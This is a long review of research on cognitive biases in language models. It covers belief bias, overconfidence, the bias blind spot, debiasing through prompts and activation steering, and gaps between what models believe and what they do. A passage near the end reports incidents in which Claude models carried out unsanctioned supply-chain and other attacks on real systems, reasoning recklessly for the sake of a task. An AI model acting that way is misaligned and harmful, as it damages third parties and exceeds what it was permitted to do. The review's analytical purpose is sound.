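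The overlap also can't be the whole explanation. When models reasoned step by step, most of their belief bias disappeared, but the overlap was about as large. Written reasoning may give a model clearer evidence about the logic, so plausibility influences the final answer less. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined only the model's state just before the answer and suggest studying how it develops during the reasoning.

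*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes earlier work on the parts of a network that process syllogisms, which provides some evidence of a related mechanism. In that work, other attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) carried information about beliefs into this process and interfered with it.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the two directions overlap because of the pretraining text, since most valid written arguments also have true premises. They did not test this. A model trained on such text could learn to treat validity and truth as nearly the same thing. This explanation would fit the evidence that belief bias depends on pretraining. Researchers could test it by adding many valid arguments with false premises to the text and checking whether the directions overlap less.

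### Hypotheses about the other two biases

One hypothesis is that models overestimate their success because they learned from optimistic text. People may publish more about projects that worked than about projects that failed, and business writing often describes new managers and new plans in confident terms. If this hypothesis is right, models should also be too optimistic about other people and other models. Kaddour and colleagues found that models overrated one another's software solutions, which fits this prediction, but a general tendency to accept plausible-looking code would explain the result equally well.

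Preference training is another possible cause, since raters may reward confident answers. To compare the two explanations, researchers could ask a model after each stage of training to predict its success on a set of tasks, then measure its actual success. Overconfidence already present after pretraining would support the first explanation, and an increase after RLHF would support the second. Either result would show an illusion of control in the narrower sense only if the model also overestimated the effect of its own choices.

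One hypothesis for the bias blind spot is that models learn a flattering description of themselves. Developers train assistants to be fair and objective, and the training examples may include answers in which the assistant says it is. A model could learn to repeat this description without becoming any less biased. This might explain why the models tested by Blandfort and Pawar predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general, although that study measured conduct rather than bias.

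A model's view of itself depends partly on what it has been told. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o either that it was ChatGPT or, falsely, that it was Gemini, then tested which name it associated with good words. When told it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini. Telling it to be neutral and unbiased made little difference. This shows that a label can change which model GPT-4o favours, but it doesn't show why a model would rate its own bias as low.

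The pretraining text could also be responsible, because people write about other people's biases while overlooking their own. Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning three copies of one pretrained model on the same data, except that the assistant's responses describe it as unbiased in the first version, describe it as biased as anyone else in the second, and never mention whether it is biased in the third. If self-description is the cause, the copies' self-ratings should differ, but their decisions should be equally biased. If the third copy still rated itself less biased than others without good grounds, the tendency would have to come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

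## Do newer models, longer reasoning or debiasing methods remove the biases?

The best models have largely stopped making belief bias errors on short syllogisms, and written reasoning usually reduces these errors in other models. Models have not improved as much on the other two biases. They still overestimate their success at real tasks, and there seem to be no published tests of a remedy for the bias blind spot. General warnings against bias help on some problems but make answers worse on others.

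### What changed as models became more capable

In 2023, results suggested that greater ability might remove human-like errors. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tested models on 150 new puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test and 50 questions with a false assumption, like the one that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). In one puzzle, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. The rice cooker therefore costs $80, but GPT-3 answered $160, which is $200 minus $40. GPT-3 answered 10.5% of the 200 questions correctly, ChatGPT 79.5% and GPT-4 97%.

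The human-like errors became more common before they disappeared. The earliest models mostly gave wrong answers that people would not give. Later models gave the tempting wrong answer more often, from 56% of the time for BLOOM and 63% for LLaMA to about 85% for the largest GPT-3 models.

These questions did not measure any of the three biases in this report. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o solved every puzzle of this kind but still gave some biased answers on syllogisms.

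Among the 14 models that Poddar and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones tended to have less belief bias, with a rank correlation of −0.57. This is partly because a model that gets 99% of the problems right makes too few errors to show much bias, and partly because some models tend to avoid answering "valid" in general. Subtracting the effect of that tendency from each model's bias score weakens the correlation to about −0.43, which could be due to chance with only 14 models. Model size did not predict bias well. GPT-OSS-20B had almost none, while Llama 3.3 70B, more than three times as large, had 8.5 points of bias even after the correction.

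Newer or larger models sometimes do worse on related biases. In *DERELAB*, GPT-5.1 showed more confirmation bias than the smaller GPT-5-mini on problems about rules with exceptions (0.94 against 0.67). *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured self-preference, a relative of the bias blind spot, in 20 models. Eight favoured their own output, nine underrated it and three showed no measurable bias either way. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a clear self-preference of 0.226, while the earlier V3-0324 scored 0.024.

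Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, find patterns in data that contain none, a bias related to the illusion of control. In one task, the models read 26 statements about one community and 13 about another, then chose a teammate from one of the two communities. The share of favourable statements was the same for both (18 of 26 and 9 of 13), but most models chose the smaller community significantly less than half the time, which the researchers count as an illusion.

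However, there is a good reason to prefer the larger community. Someone who starts by treating every possible share of good behaviour as equally likely should estimate that share at (18 + 1)/(26 + 2), or 67.9%, for the larger community and (9 + 1)/(13 + 2), or 66.7%, for the smaller one. The difference is tiny, but a respondent who has to choose could reasonably pick the larger community every time. The models' consistent preference for it may therefore be statistically sounder than people's more even split.

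Few results exist for models released in 2026. There seem to be none from the standard belief bias test with all four kinds of syllogism, on the bias blind spot, or on the illusion of control in Langer's sense of influence over chance events. Some 2026 models have been tested for self-preference, but those tests don't measure the bias blind spot. *Blind Spots* did test 2026 models for overconfidence about real tasks, and found it even in its best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2.

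### When longer reasoning should help

Written reasoning should help most when a model can derive the right answer from the prompt, and syllogisms are the clearest case. A model can replace words such as "flowers" and "roses" with letters, then check whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Neither step depends on whether the conclusion is true in the real world.

Longer reasoning may help with only some forms of the illusion of control. A model playing Lee and colleagues' slot machine can calculate that betting loses money on average, but a model cannot work out from the description of a programming task how often it solves such tasks.

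Reasoning should help least with a question such as "How often do you follow the crowd?", because the answer depends on the model's past behaviour, which isn't in the prompt. A longer answer may only add detail to a general description of AI assistants.

The evidence mostly fits this prediction. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' study of ten open models, step-by-step reasoning removed most of the belief bias. In *DERELAB*, extended thinking suppressed Qwen3-32B's confirmation bias on problems that also have a derivable answer. The only relevant comparison for the bias blind spot is in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, where DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and chat model V3 scored nearly the same. Reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Pro also remain overconfident about their work.

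*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning on six other biases, using 30 of the management scenarios written by Malberg and colleagues. One of the biases was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. The study compared reasoning models from four companies with versions that did not reason, and measured how far an irrelevant feature of the prompt moved each model's answer. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means movement across the whole scale.

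The reasoning models were no less biased. Their average score was 0.031 higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. No model's score reliably fell when it reasoned for longer. The best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reasoning rose from zero to an average of about 620 tokens as Kraishan raised the limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the limit. The study therefore can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

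The scoring may also hide some benefits, because it counts movement in either direction as bias, including movement opposite to the usual human pattern. All seven models moved in the opposite direction on loss aversion. Kraishan notes that a model would do this if it simply chose the option worth more on average. If reasoning helped a model work out which option that was, the model could look more biased. This objection doesn't apply to anchoring, which moved every model in the human direction and did not decrease with more reasoning.

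*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices that have no correct answer to work out. Four small models chose between risky options, and the researchers estimated how strongly each model favoured an option because of its position in the list. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger preference for the opposite position. Reasoning generally made the models' choices more consistent, which may have magnified a preference they already had.

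### What happens when a prompt warns the model

*CogBias* directly tests a warning against the illusion of control. It covers four families of bias: errors of judgement, effects of how information is presented, social stereotypes, and habits of response such as choosing the first option. For the judgement family, it uses 100 scenarios for each of the 30 biases in the collection by Malberg and colleagues. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

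Each model answered a control prompt, then the same prompt with a feature that tends to trigger the bias. It also answered the triggering prompt with a warning in front, which told it to think carefully, use only objective facts and expected outcomes, and evaluate all options fairly. An answer counts as accurate if it matches the model's answer to the control prompt. The paper labels the two columns of results "biased" and "neutral", but both come from prompts that contain the trigger. These were some of the averages for the three models:

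| | Trigger only | Trigger with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| Framing effect | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Halo effect | 57.9% | 44.6% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 42.8% | 21.8% |

Hyperbolic discounting is the tendency to be much less patient about rewards that are close in time. Someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The warning halved accuracy on this bias and lowered the average for the judgement family by 4.4 points.

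The gain on the illusion of control was about 23 more matching answers out of 300, and more than three-quarters of the answers still didn't match. This gain was the largest among the 30 biases. The largest of many results is usually partly luck, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller gain.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the warning reduced the bias, because its printed control prompts contain no warning. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of success in the control version and 70% with the trigger. If the warning makes it answer 50% with or without the trigger, the trigger no longer has any effect, but the answer still counts as inaccurate because it differs from 60%. A general shift towards caution could also bring an inflated estimate back to the control answer by accident. Researchers would need a fourth version, with the warning but no trigger, to separate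 these effects.

### Why a warning can backfire

A warning says that something may be wrong with an answer without saying what the right answer is. The model may then become more cautious about everything. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found this with questions about social stereotypes. Some questions gave too little information to answer, so "unknown" was correct, while others stated the answer. These were the results for Mistral-7B with and without a short added phrase meant to make it consider bias:

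| | No added phrase | Added phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information: correct "unknown" | 36% | 90% |
| Enough information: correct answer | 77% | 17% |
| Enough information: wrong "unknown" | 13% | 77% |

The model had mostly learned to avoid answering. Its bias score improved slightly on the questions with enough information, from 4.69 to 3.10, because the score excludes every "unknown" answer. A warning against belief bias could fail in the same way. If a model called nearly every argument invalid, it would stop accepting invalid arguments with true conclusions, but it would also reject valid arguments.

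Giving a model examples of correct answers can also lower its accuracy. Poddar and colleagues put four worked syllogisms in the prompt, including one designed to show the difference between a believable conclusion and a valid one, and average accuracy fell from 82.7% to 79.1%. But in the older study by Hagendorff and Fabi, examples helped GPT-3 greatly, and its accuracy reached 77.5% after 45 examples. The puzzles in that study were very similar within each type, so GPT-3 could often copy the method from an example.

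Instructions seem more promising when they name a specific step. Lee and colleagues told models to maximise their final balance at the slot machine, and this did not narrow the gap in bankruptcies between games with self-chosen bets and games with fixed bets. Telling them to maximise expected value did narrow it, in every model that had such a gap. The goal of a large final balance can seem to justify a risky bet, whereas calculating expected value shows that every bet loses money on average.

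In the anchoring problems, Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five problems, but only by about 9% on average, and with so few problems the result could be due to chance. A similar instruction for the illusion of control, which nobody seems to have tested, could ask the model to state a project's usual success rate and then justify any departure from it.

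### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can try to reduce a bias without changing the prompt. *CogBias* first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those states, to distinguish prompts that trigger a bias from prompts with an added warning. The probe was over 99% accurate, but it was mainly detecting the warning. *CogBias* then added a sentence of guidance to both prompts, with almost the same wording in each. One version said that similar past cases often predict future performance reliably, and the other said that they do not. The probe was still about 98% accurate on average.

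The new design is better, but the two prompts still give opposite advice. A probe could succeed by detecting whether the model has been told to trust past cases, even if the model's answer is the same either way. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe has found the bias.

For activation steering, the researchers took the average difference between the two kinds of state and subtracted it from the model's state at an early or middle layer. This reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. But random directions worked nearly as well, with the learned directions reducing it by only 1.6% more, so most of the benefit may come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a particular bias. Steering against judgement biases also lowered Qwen's scores on 25 tests of other abilities by an average of 19 points, while Llama's fell by less than one.

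Belief bias offers a better target for steering because each argument has a correct answer. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, generated about 16,000 syllogisms, half of them valid, with plausible and implausible content. They used 2,400 to find a steering direction and another 2,400 to test it. The direction is the average internal state when a model judges an argument correctly minus the average when it judges one wrongly:

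v = μ_correct − μ_wrong

The researchers add α × v to the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They do this in the third quarter of the network's layers, where probes had found the most information about validity and plausibility. The number α sets the strength and can be negative. With the best α for each model, the results included:

| | Accuracy | Content effect |
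|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% to 73.6% | 44.0 to 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% to 83.3% | 8.5 to 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% to 89.9% | 5.4 to 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | no gain | no gain |

This measure of the content effect has the same flaw as the SemEval competition's. A model that gives every argument the same answer scores 50 for both accuracy and content effect. Llama 3.2 1B started close to those scores, so steering may mainly have stopped it from giving the same answer too often.

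The experiments with α support this interpretation. Negative values generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive values improved it on invalid ones. A fixed value therefore acts much like a change in the threshold for answering "valid". That helps a model whose threshold is too high or too low, but not one that rejects valid arguments about as often as it accepts invalid ones.

Valentino and colleagues solved this problem by choosing the sign of α separately for each argument. Their method, K-CAST, compares the model's state with stored states from training arguments labelled valid or invalid. It steers the model towards "valid" if most of the nearest stored states come from valid arguments, and towards "invalid" otherwise. K-CAST raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and lowered its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0.

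The gain is large, but K-CAST in effect adds a classifier, trained on labelled syllogisms, that predicts whether the argument is valid and steers the model toward that answer. The gain still shows that the model's internal state contained better evidence about validity than its answers did. This result leaves open whether the method would work on arguments unlike those in its training set.

The side effects of fixed steering varied by model. Measured by perplexity, Gemma became 8.6% worse at predicting ordinary English text and Llama 3.2 1B became 2% worse. On ProntoQA, a test of reasoning from several premises, Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 52.2%, while Llama 3.2 1B improved by 4 points and Qwen2.5 7B by 3. Gemma also lost 6 points on a test of cases where formal logic and factual knowledge give different answers, so strengthening its formal logic may have weakened its use of relevant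 facts.

A later method, described in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, doesn't need to classify the argument first. It trains small networks to take the model's state for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" and predict its state for "All X need Y". It then steers the model towards that abstract version, which has no content to believe or doubt.

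### What access each remedy needs

The remedies differ in how much control they require over the model:

| Remedy | Access needed | Where it has helped | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Prompt | Some judgement biases | Can cause excessive caution |
| Instruction to do a specific calculation | Prompt | Gambling with self-chosen bets | Needs an agreed calculation |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Prompt or a setting | Belief bias | Little effect on anchoring |
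| Asking a copy that lacks the biasing information | A second query | Decisions about people | Someone must know what to leave out |
| External logic program | Extra software | Belief bias | Needs an accurate translation of the argument |
| Activation steering | Internal states | Belief bias | Can harm other abilities |
| Further training on logic problems | The training process | Belief bias | Doesn't remove all of the bias |

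Anyone who uses a chat model can try the first four. Christian and Mazor's blinded copies and Fu and colleagues' lookup table don't rely on the model to correct itself, which may be why they worked better than general instructions. Steering requires access to a model's internal states, which companies don't release for models such as GPT or Claude, so only the companies themselves could steer those models. In a 2024 study by Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, cited by Valentino and colleagues, further training (fine-tuning) made models more accurate on logic problems but did not fully remove the effect of believability. Song and colleagues warn that biases often return when the context changes, so a remedy that works on syllogisms needs a separate test on contracts or scientific papers.

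A model would need a record of its past errors to rate its own bias accurately, and none of these methods supplies one. Researchers could put that record in the prompt, along with the error rates of people and other models on the same problems. The model could then work out how it compares with them, and longer reasoning might help. If it still rated itself as less biased than the record showed, lack of information could not explain the error.

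## Do models that reason well also decide well?

Models that reason well generally decide well too. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, models that scored higher on theoretical rationality usually also scored higher on practical rationality. Other studies, however, have found models that diagnose a problem correctly and then respond badly. The three biases discussed here are poor evidence of a gap between reasoning and deciding, because all three are mainly errors about what to believe.

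Zhou and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's trouble with practical tests as a sign of a gap between reasoning well and deciding well. This interpretation depends on which tests they counted as practical.

### How the benchmark sorts its tests

In the cognitive science domain, Zhou and colleagues classify reasoning puzzles as tests of theoretical rationality and all five biases as tests of practical rationality. Belief bias doesn't fit this scheme, because someone who accepts an invalid argument is wrong about what follows from the premises and may never act on the mistake. The bias blind spot is a false belief about oneself. The illusion of control is a false belief about one's influence or chances, although it can easily lead to a bad decision.

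The models that Barkan and colleagues tested on paid contracts made roughly rational decisions from inflated forecasts. Similarly, suppose someone is offered a bet that wins $10 or loses $12, each with a 50% chance, for an average loss of $1. If they think their chance of winning is 60%, they expect to gain $1.20 on average (0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $12). If they only want more money, taking the bet is the right choice given what they believe, and their only mistake is overestimating their chance of winning.

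Other labels in the benchmark are also hard to defend. It classes overconfidence as theoretical but the illusion of control, a closely related bias, as practical. It also classes judging whether a man is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor as practical, although this is purely a question of probability. The paper labels questionnaires about critical and open-minded thinking as practical in its summary table and theoretical in its text. The labels don't change the score on any single test, but they make a comparison between the two groups hard to interpret.

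### What a real gap would look like

Philosophers distinguish reasons for belief from reasons for action. Under this distinction, a failure of practical rationality requires a belief, a goal, and an action that doesn't fit them. For example, a person might keep reading a mystery novel while judging that they ought to be working.

To find the same failure in a model, researchers have to establish all three parts. If they don't measure the model's belief, a bad action may just follow from a wrong belief. They also need to know the model's goal, because otherwise the action may not be bad at all. For example, a model that turns down a favourable bet might be avoiding risk, which is irrational only if its goal was to win as much as possible on average.

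A correct belief about the facts doesn't settle what to do. A doctor who has correctly diagnosed an infection still has to work out whether a drug's benefits outweigh its side effects. If she gets that wrong, she has made an error of reasoning about which action is best. The gap between reasoning and action is clearest when someone concludes that one action is best and then takes another.

### What the benchmark's own scores show

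Zhou and colleagues report a strong correlation between theoretical and practical scores across the models they tested. GPT-4 had the best scores on both, and the smallest open models had the worst. The exception was GPT-3.5, which had a high theoretical score and a low practical one. These results suggest that strong reasoning does not often come with poor decisions.

The correlation has limits as evidence. Large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, so nearly any two sets of tests would be correlated across models of such different sizes. Scores can also correlate perfectly even if every model does worse on practice than on theory, as they would if three models scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on theory and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on practice.

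Comparing the models with people gives some idea of whether they share such a gap. The benchmark's appendix lists 17 cognitive science scores for each model and for people. Averaging them by type, with thinking dispositions counted as theoretical, shows how far each model was ahead of people:

| | 12 theoretical tests | All 5 biases | 4 biases, without illusion of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
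| o1 | +0.27 | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.24 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.27 | +0.07 | +0.23 |

All four models had a larger lead over people on the theoretical tests than on the bias tests, as the claim predicts. But much of the difference comes from the illusion of control, which the benchmark tested with only one or two questions. Another large part comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which all four models beat people by 0.79. Without that test, GPT-4o's lead on the theoretical tests falls to 0.06, about the same as its lead on the four biases other than the illusion of control.

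GPT-4o did not excel at theoretical rationality. It scored below people on deductive (0.69 against 0.84), causal (0.52 against 0.82) and inductive reasoning (0.50 against 0.64), and slightly below them on defeasible reasoning (0.50 against 0.56), which involves withdrawing a conclusion when new information undermines it. The models o1 and DeepSeek-V3 came closer to excelling, since they scored below people on only one of these four tests, deductive reasoning.

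Of the five biases, only regret aversion is directly about choosing. Hindsight bias and the three biases discussed here are mistakes about what is or was true. GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-V3 did better than people on regret aversion, and DeepSeek-R1 did as well as people. The test probably has only three questions, so these results are weak evidence that the models choose well, but they don't show that the models choose badly.

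The game theory domain is better for finding practical problems, because its prompts state a goal and the models have to act. Most models did worse than people in this domain. In one game, two players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of the average wins. The lower number always wins. If the players pick 20 and 50, for example, two-thirds of the average is about 23, closer to 20. Picking 0 is therefore the safest choice, and Zhou and colleagues give it a score of 1, while a pick of 50 gets 0.5.

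A model could score low in this game because it worked out the right number but picked another, or because it never worked out the right number. Zhou and colleagues scored only the number each model picked, but the prompt also asks for the model's thoughts, so researchers could compare the two.

### Computing the right choice and taking another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons. Each button pays a random reward around its own average, which the player doesn't know. On each press, the player has to choose between the best button so far and an untried one that might be better.

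A well-known method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", handles this by giving each button a score and pressing the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the player learns more about the button. For an untried button n is 0, so the bonus is infinite, and the method tries every button once before repeating any.

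Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write down this method, calculate the scores and act on them. In their printed example, the model had pressed blue four times, for an average of 0.49, and green seven times, for an average of about 0.8. With t = 11, both buttons have a score of about 1.6. The model miscalculated the scores as 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, but it correctly gave all the untried buttons an infinite score. It then pressed green instead of an untried button.

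Over 64 games, the model's scores identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, a pattern researchers call the knowing-doing gap. It chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, or 64% according to the paper's introduction.

The example suggests that the 87% overstates how well the model identified the best button. Just before acting, the model stated that green had the highest score, which contradicted the infinite scores it had calculated a few lines earlier. It then acted on that false conclusion. Schmied and colleagues count the working as correct if the calculated scores point to the right button, whatever the model concludes from them.

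The problem also seems specific to exploring unknown options. When the researchers made Gemma 2 27B try every button once at the start of the game, it did almost as well as UCB. Once it had some information about each button, it chose sensibly.

Following UCB doesn't always produce the highest total, either. With 20 buttons, UCB uses its first 20 presses to try each one, which leaves only 30 to use what it has learned. In these games, the two larger Gemma models lost less reward than UCB did. A model that presses a good button it already knows may be disobeying the instruction to follow UCB while still working toward a high total.

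*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the knowing-doing gap as a failure of execution, in which a model can write a correct algorithm but can't carry it out reliably. The remedy it describes is to have a separate program run the algorithm. That would have worked in the Gemma example, because a program that selects the highest score would have selected infinity over 1.47.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

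Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button, and were trained on the reward they received. Both collected more reward after training. In games with ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried about 40% of the buttons before training and about 12 percentage points more afterwards. Adding a bonus for each new button tried during training raised the share to about 70%.

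The written reasoning was important. When the researchers trained the smallest model to choose without it, the model barely matched the untrained version's performance with reasoning.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they report the gap only for the 27-billion-parameter model without this training, while their main training results cover the two smaller models. Training improved the smaller models' decisions, but the improvement could have come from better reasoning, from following the reasoning more closely, or from a habit of trying new buttons.

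*PaperGuide* (2026) measured the gap between calculation and choice directly, in a smaller experiment with three buttons. It compared Qwen2.5-7B with PaperGuide-7B, a model trained to read research papers efficiently. Qwen2.5-7B correctly calculated which button was best in only 13.7% of steps, and in those steps it pressed that button 41.6% of the time, compared with 33% for pressing at random. PaperGuide-7B calculated correctly in 16.5% of steps and pressed the right button in 50.3% of those. Training on a different task may therefore have made the model slightly more likely to act on its calculations, but the main problem for both models was that they rarely got the calculation right.

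### Diagnosing a problem without solving it

Newer models can also make bad decisions even when they diagnose the situation well. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, changed over time, and the models received only indirect signs of them. Each week, each model placed an order and wrote a diagnosis of the situation.

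Deb and Krishnan compared each model's costs with those of two simple programs. One topped up the stock to a fixed level without using any of the signs, and had a skill score of 0. The other used Bayes' rule to estimate the hidden conditions from the same signs the model received, then chose the cheapest plan it could find, and had a score of 1.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but their skill scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. The two models that recognised problems slightly faster than the others did worse than the program that ignored every sign.

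Some of the failures came from doing too little. In simulations with long port delays, the importer ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which the model had correctly diagnosed a problem. Part of this was unavoidable, because the easiest problems to notice are also the most severe. The two models with the lowest skill scores ran out of stock least often in such weeks, so they probably scored low because they spent too much on protection.

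A correct diagnosis can lead to overspending. Flying in a unit costs $15, and failing to supply a customer costs $20 a unit. If a spare unit has no later use, flying it in is worthwhile only when the chance of needing it is above 75%. A manager who correctly recognises that the port is congested, but flies in a unit with only a 50% chance of being needed, spends $15 to save $10 on average.

Deb and Krishnan graded the models' diagnoses but not their reasoning about costs. The models may have worked out the right order and then placed a different one, but it's at least as likely that they never worked it out. The models were also at a disadvantage because the better of the two programs had the exact probabilities behind each hidden condition, while they had only a description in words.

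### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

Other researchers ask a model for a probability and a decision about the same case, then check whether the two are consistent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to four medical diagnosis tasks. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other.

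The main test checks whether a model's decisions use information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. If that 30% reflects all the information the model has about them, it should diagnose the disease no more often in the sick patients than in the healthy ones. If most of the patients it diagnoses do have the disease, its decisions use information that is missing from the stated probability.

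All 16 combinations of model and task showed some extra information of this kind, but the amount was small for the stronger models. Knowing the decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions shifted consistently as their stated probabilities rose, and found a clear violation in only one of the 16 combinations.

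Zhou and colleagues describe models that do better in theory than in practice. The mismatch here is the opposite, since the models' decisions reflected slightly more knowledge than their stated beliefs did.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single underlying degree of belief could explain all of a model's answers about a case. For each case, they gave nine models 16 prompts about one uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf. The models had to give a probability in response to some prompts and make a decision in response to others. Smolin and Wilder estimated the degree of belief from some of the answers, then used it to predict the rest.

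This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weak ones. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability was enough to achieve more than 90% of the predictive performance.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the wording of a decision mattered. They told a model to act if the probability was above one-third, told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that won two points or lost one. All three versions imply the same threshold, because acting is better on average when the probability is above one-third. Weaker models applied different thresholds to the three versions, and often bet only at a higher probability. In the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, these differences largely disappeared.

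These tests measure consistency rather than accuracy. A model that always overestimated its influence and acted on that estimate would pass them despite a strong illusion of control. They also cover single decisions, which are much simpler than 26 weeks of stock orders.

Models seem less able to report how likely they are to choose something. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that a model's stated probabilities of making each choice differed from those implied by its actual choices. The model failed to predict its own behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar found similar failures, but this doesn't show that its choices were bad.

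### A gap measured inside a model

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated a model's beliefs from its internal states instead of asking for them. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained probes to read its position, and whether it had the key, from its internal states. They also inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. They then calculated:

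belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

For example, suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is in a place where moving up is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it is in one where the values are reversed. Moving up is then worth 0.8 on average and moving right 0.2. If the model moves right, the gap is 0.6.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. The probes decoded the model's position less accurately after it had reasoned, so the improvement did not come from a more accurate estimate of its position.

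The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had to infer the model's values. In new positions, the inferred values predicted the right one of the four moves 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The gap might be larger before reasoning partly because the researchers' estimate of the model's values was poor.

In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. The reports came from separate queries, so the model may not have produced that information when choosing a move. The examples therefore may not be pure failures to act on a belief.

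### Why might belief and action come apart?

The results for gpt-oss-20b mostly count against one explanation, that the link between a model's reasoning and its actions is weak. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its move tended to follow the new text. The model also usually settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning and then kept to it. The Gemma example fits a weak link better, because a correct calculation had little effect on the choice. Even there, though, the model wrote a false conclusion before acting on it.

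A second explanation is that the prompts differ, since asking whether an action is harmful invites a moral judgement and giving an instruction to complete a task invites a plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) why Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on. Asking a model later whether such an attack is harmful would not show how it had reasoned at the time. Different prompts can't explain the results for Gemma or the stock managers, because those models gave their reasoning and their decision in the same task.

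A model that does something it calls harmful also isn't necessarily irrational in the practical sense, since its goal may have been to finish the task regardless of the harm. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concerns other cases in which Claude models attacked real systems. It separates biased reasoning, in which the models dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet, from recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. Biased reasoning is an error of belief, but recklessness is mainly a fault in the model's priorities, and better reasoning about the facts might not correct it.

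The third explanation is that the model has no stable belief for its actions to contradict. Smolin and Wilder describe a philosophical view on which a system has a belief only if we can predict its actions by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. On this view, a model that constantly acted against a supposed belief would not hold it. A gap between belief and action could exist only as an exception in otherwise coherent behaviour.

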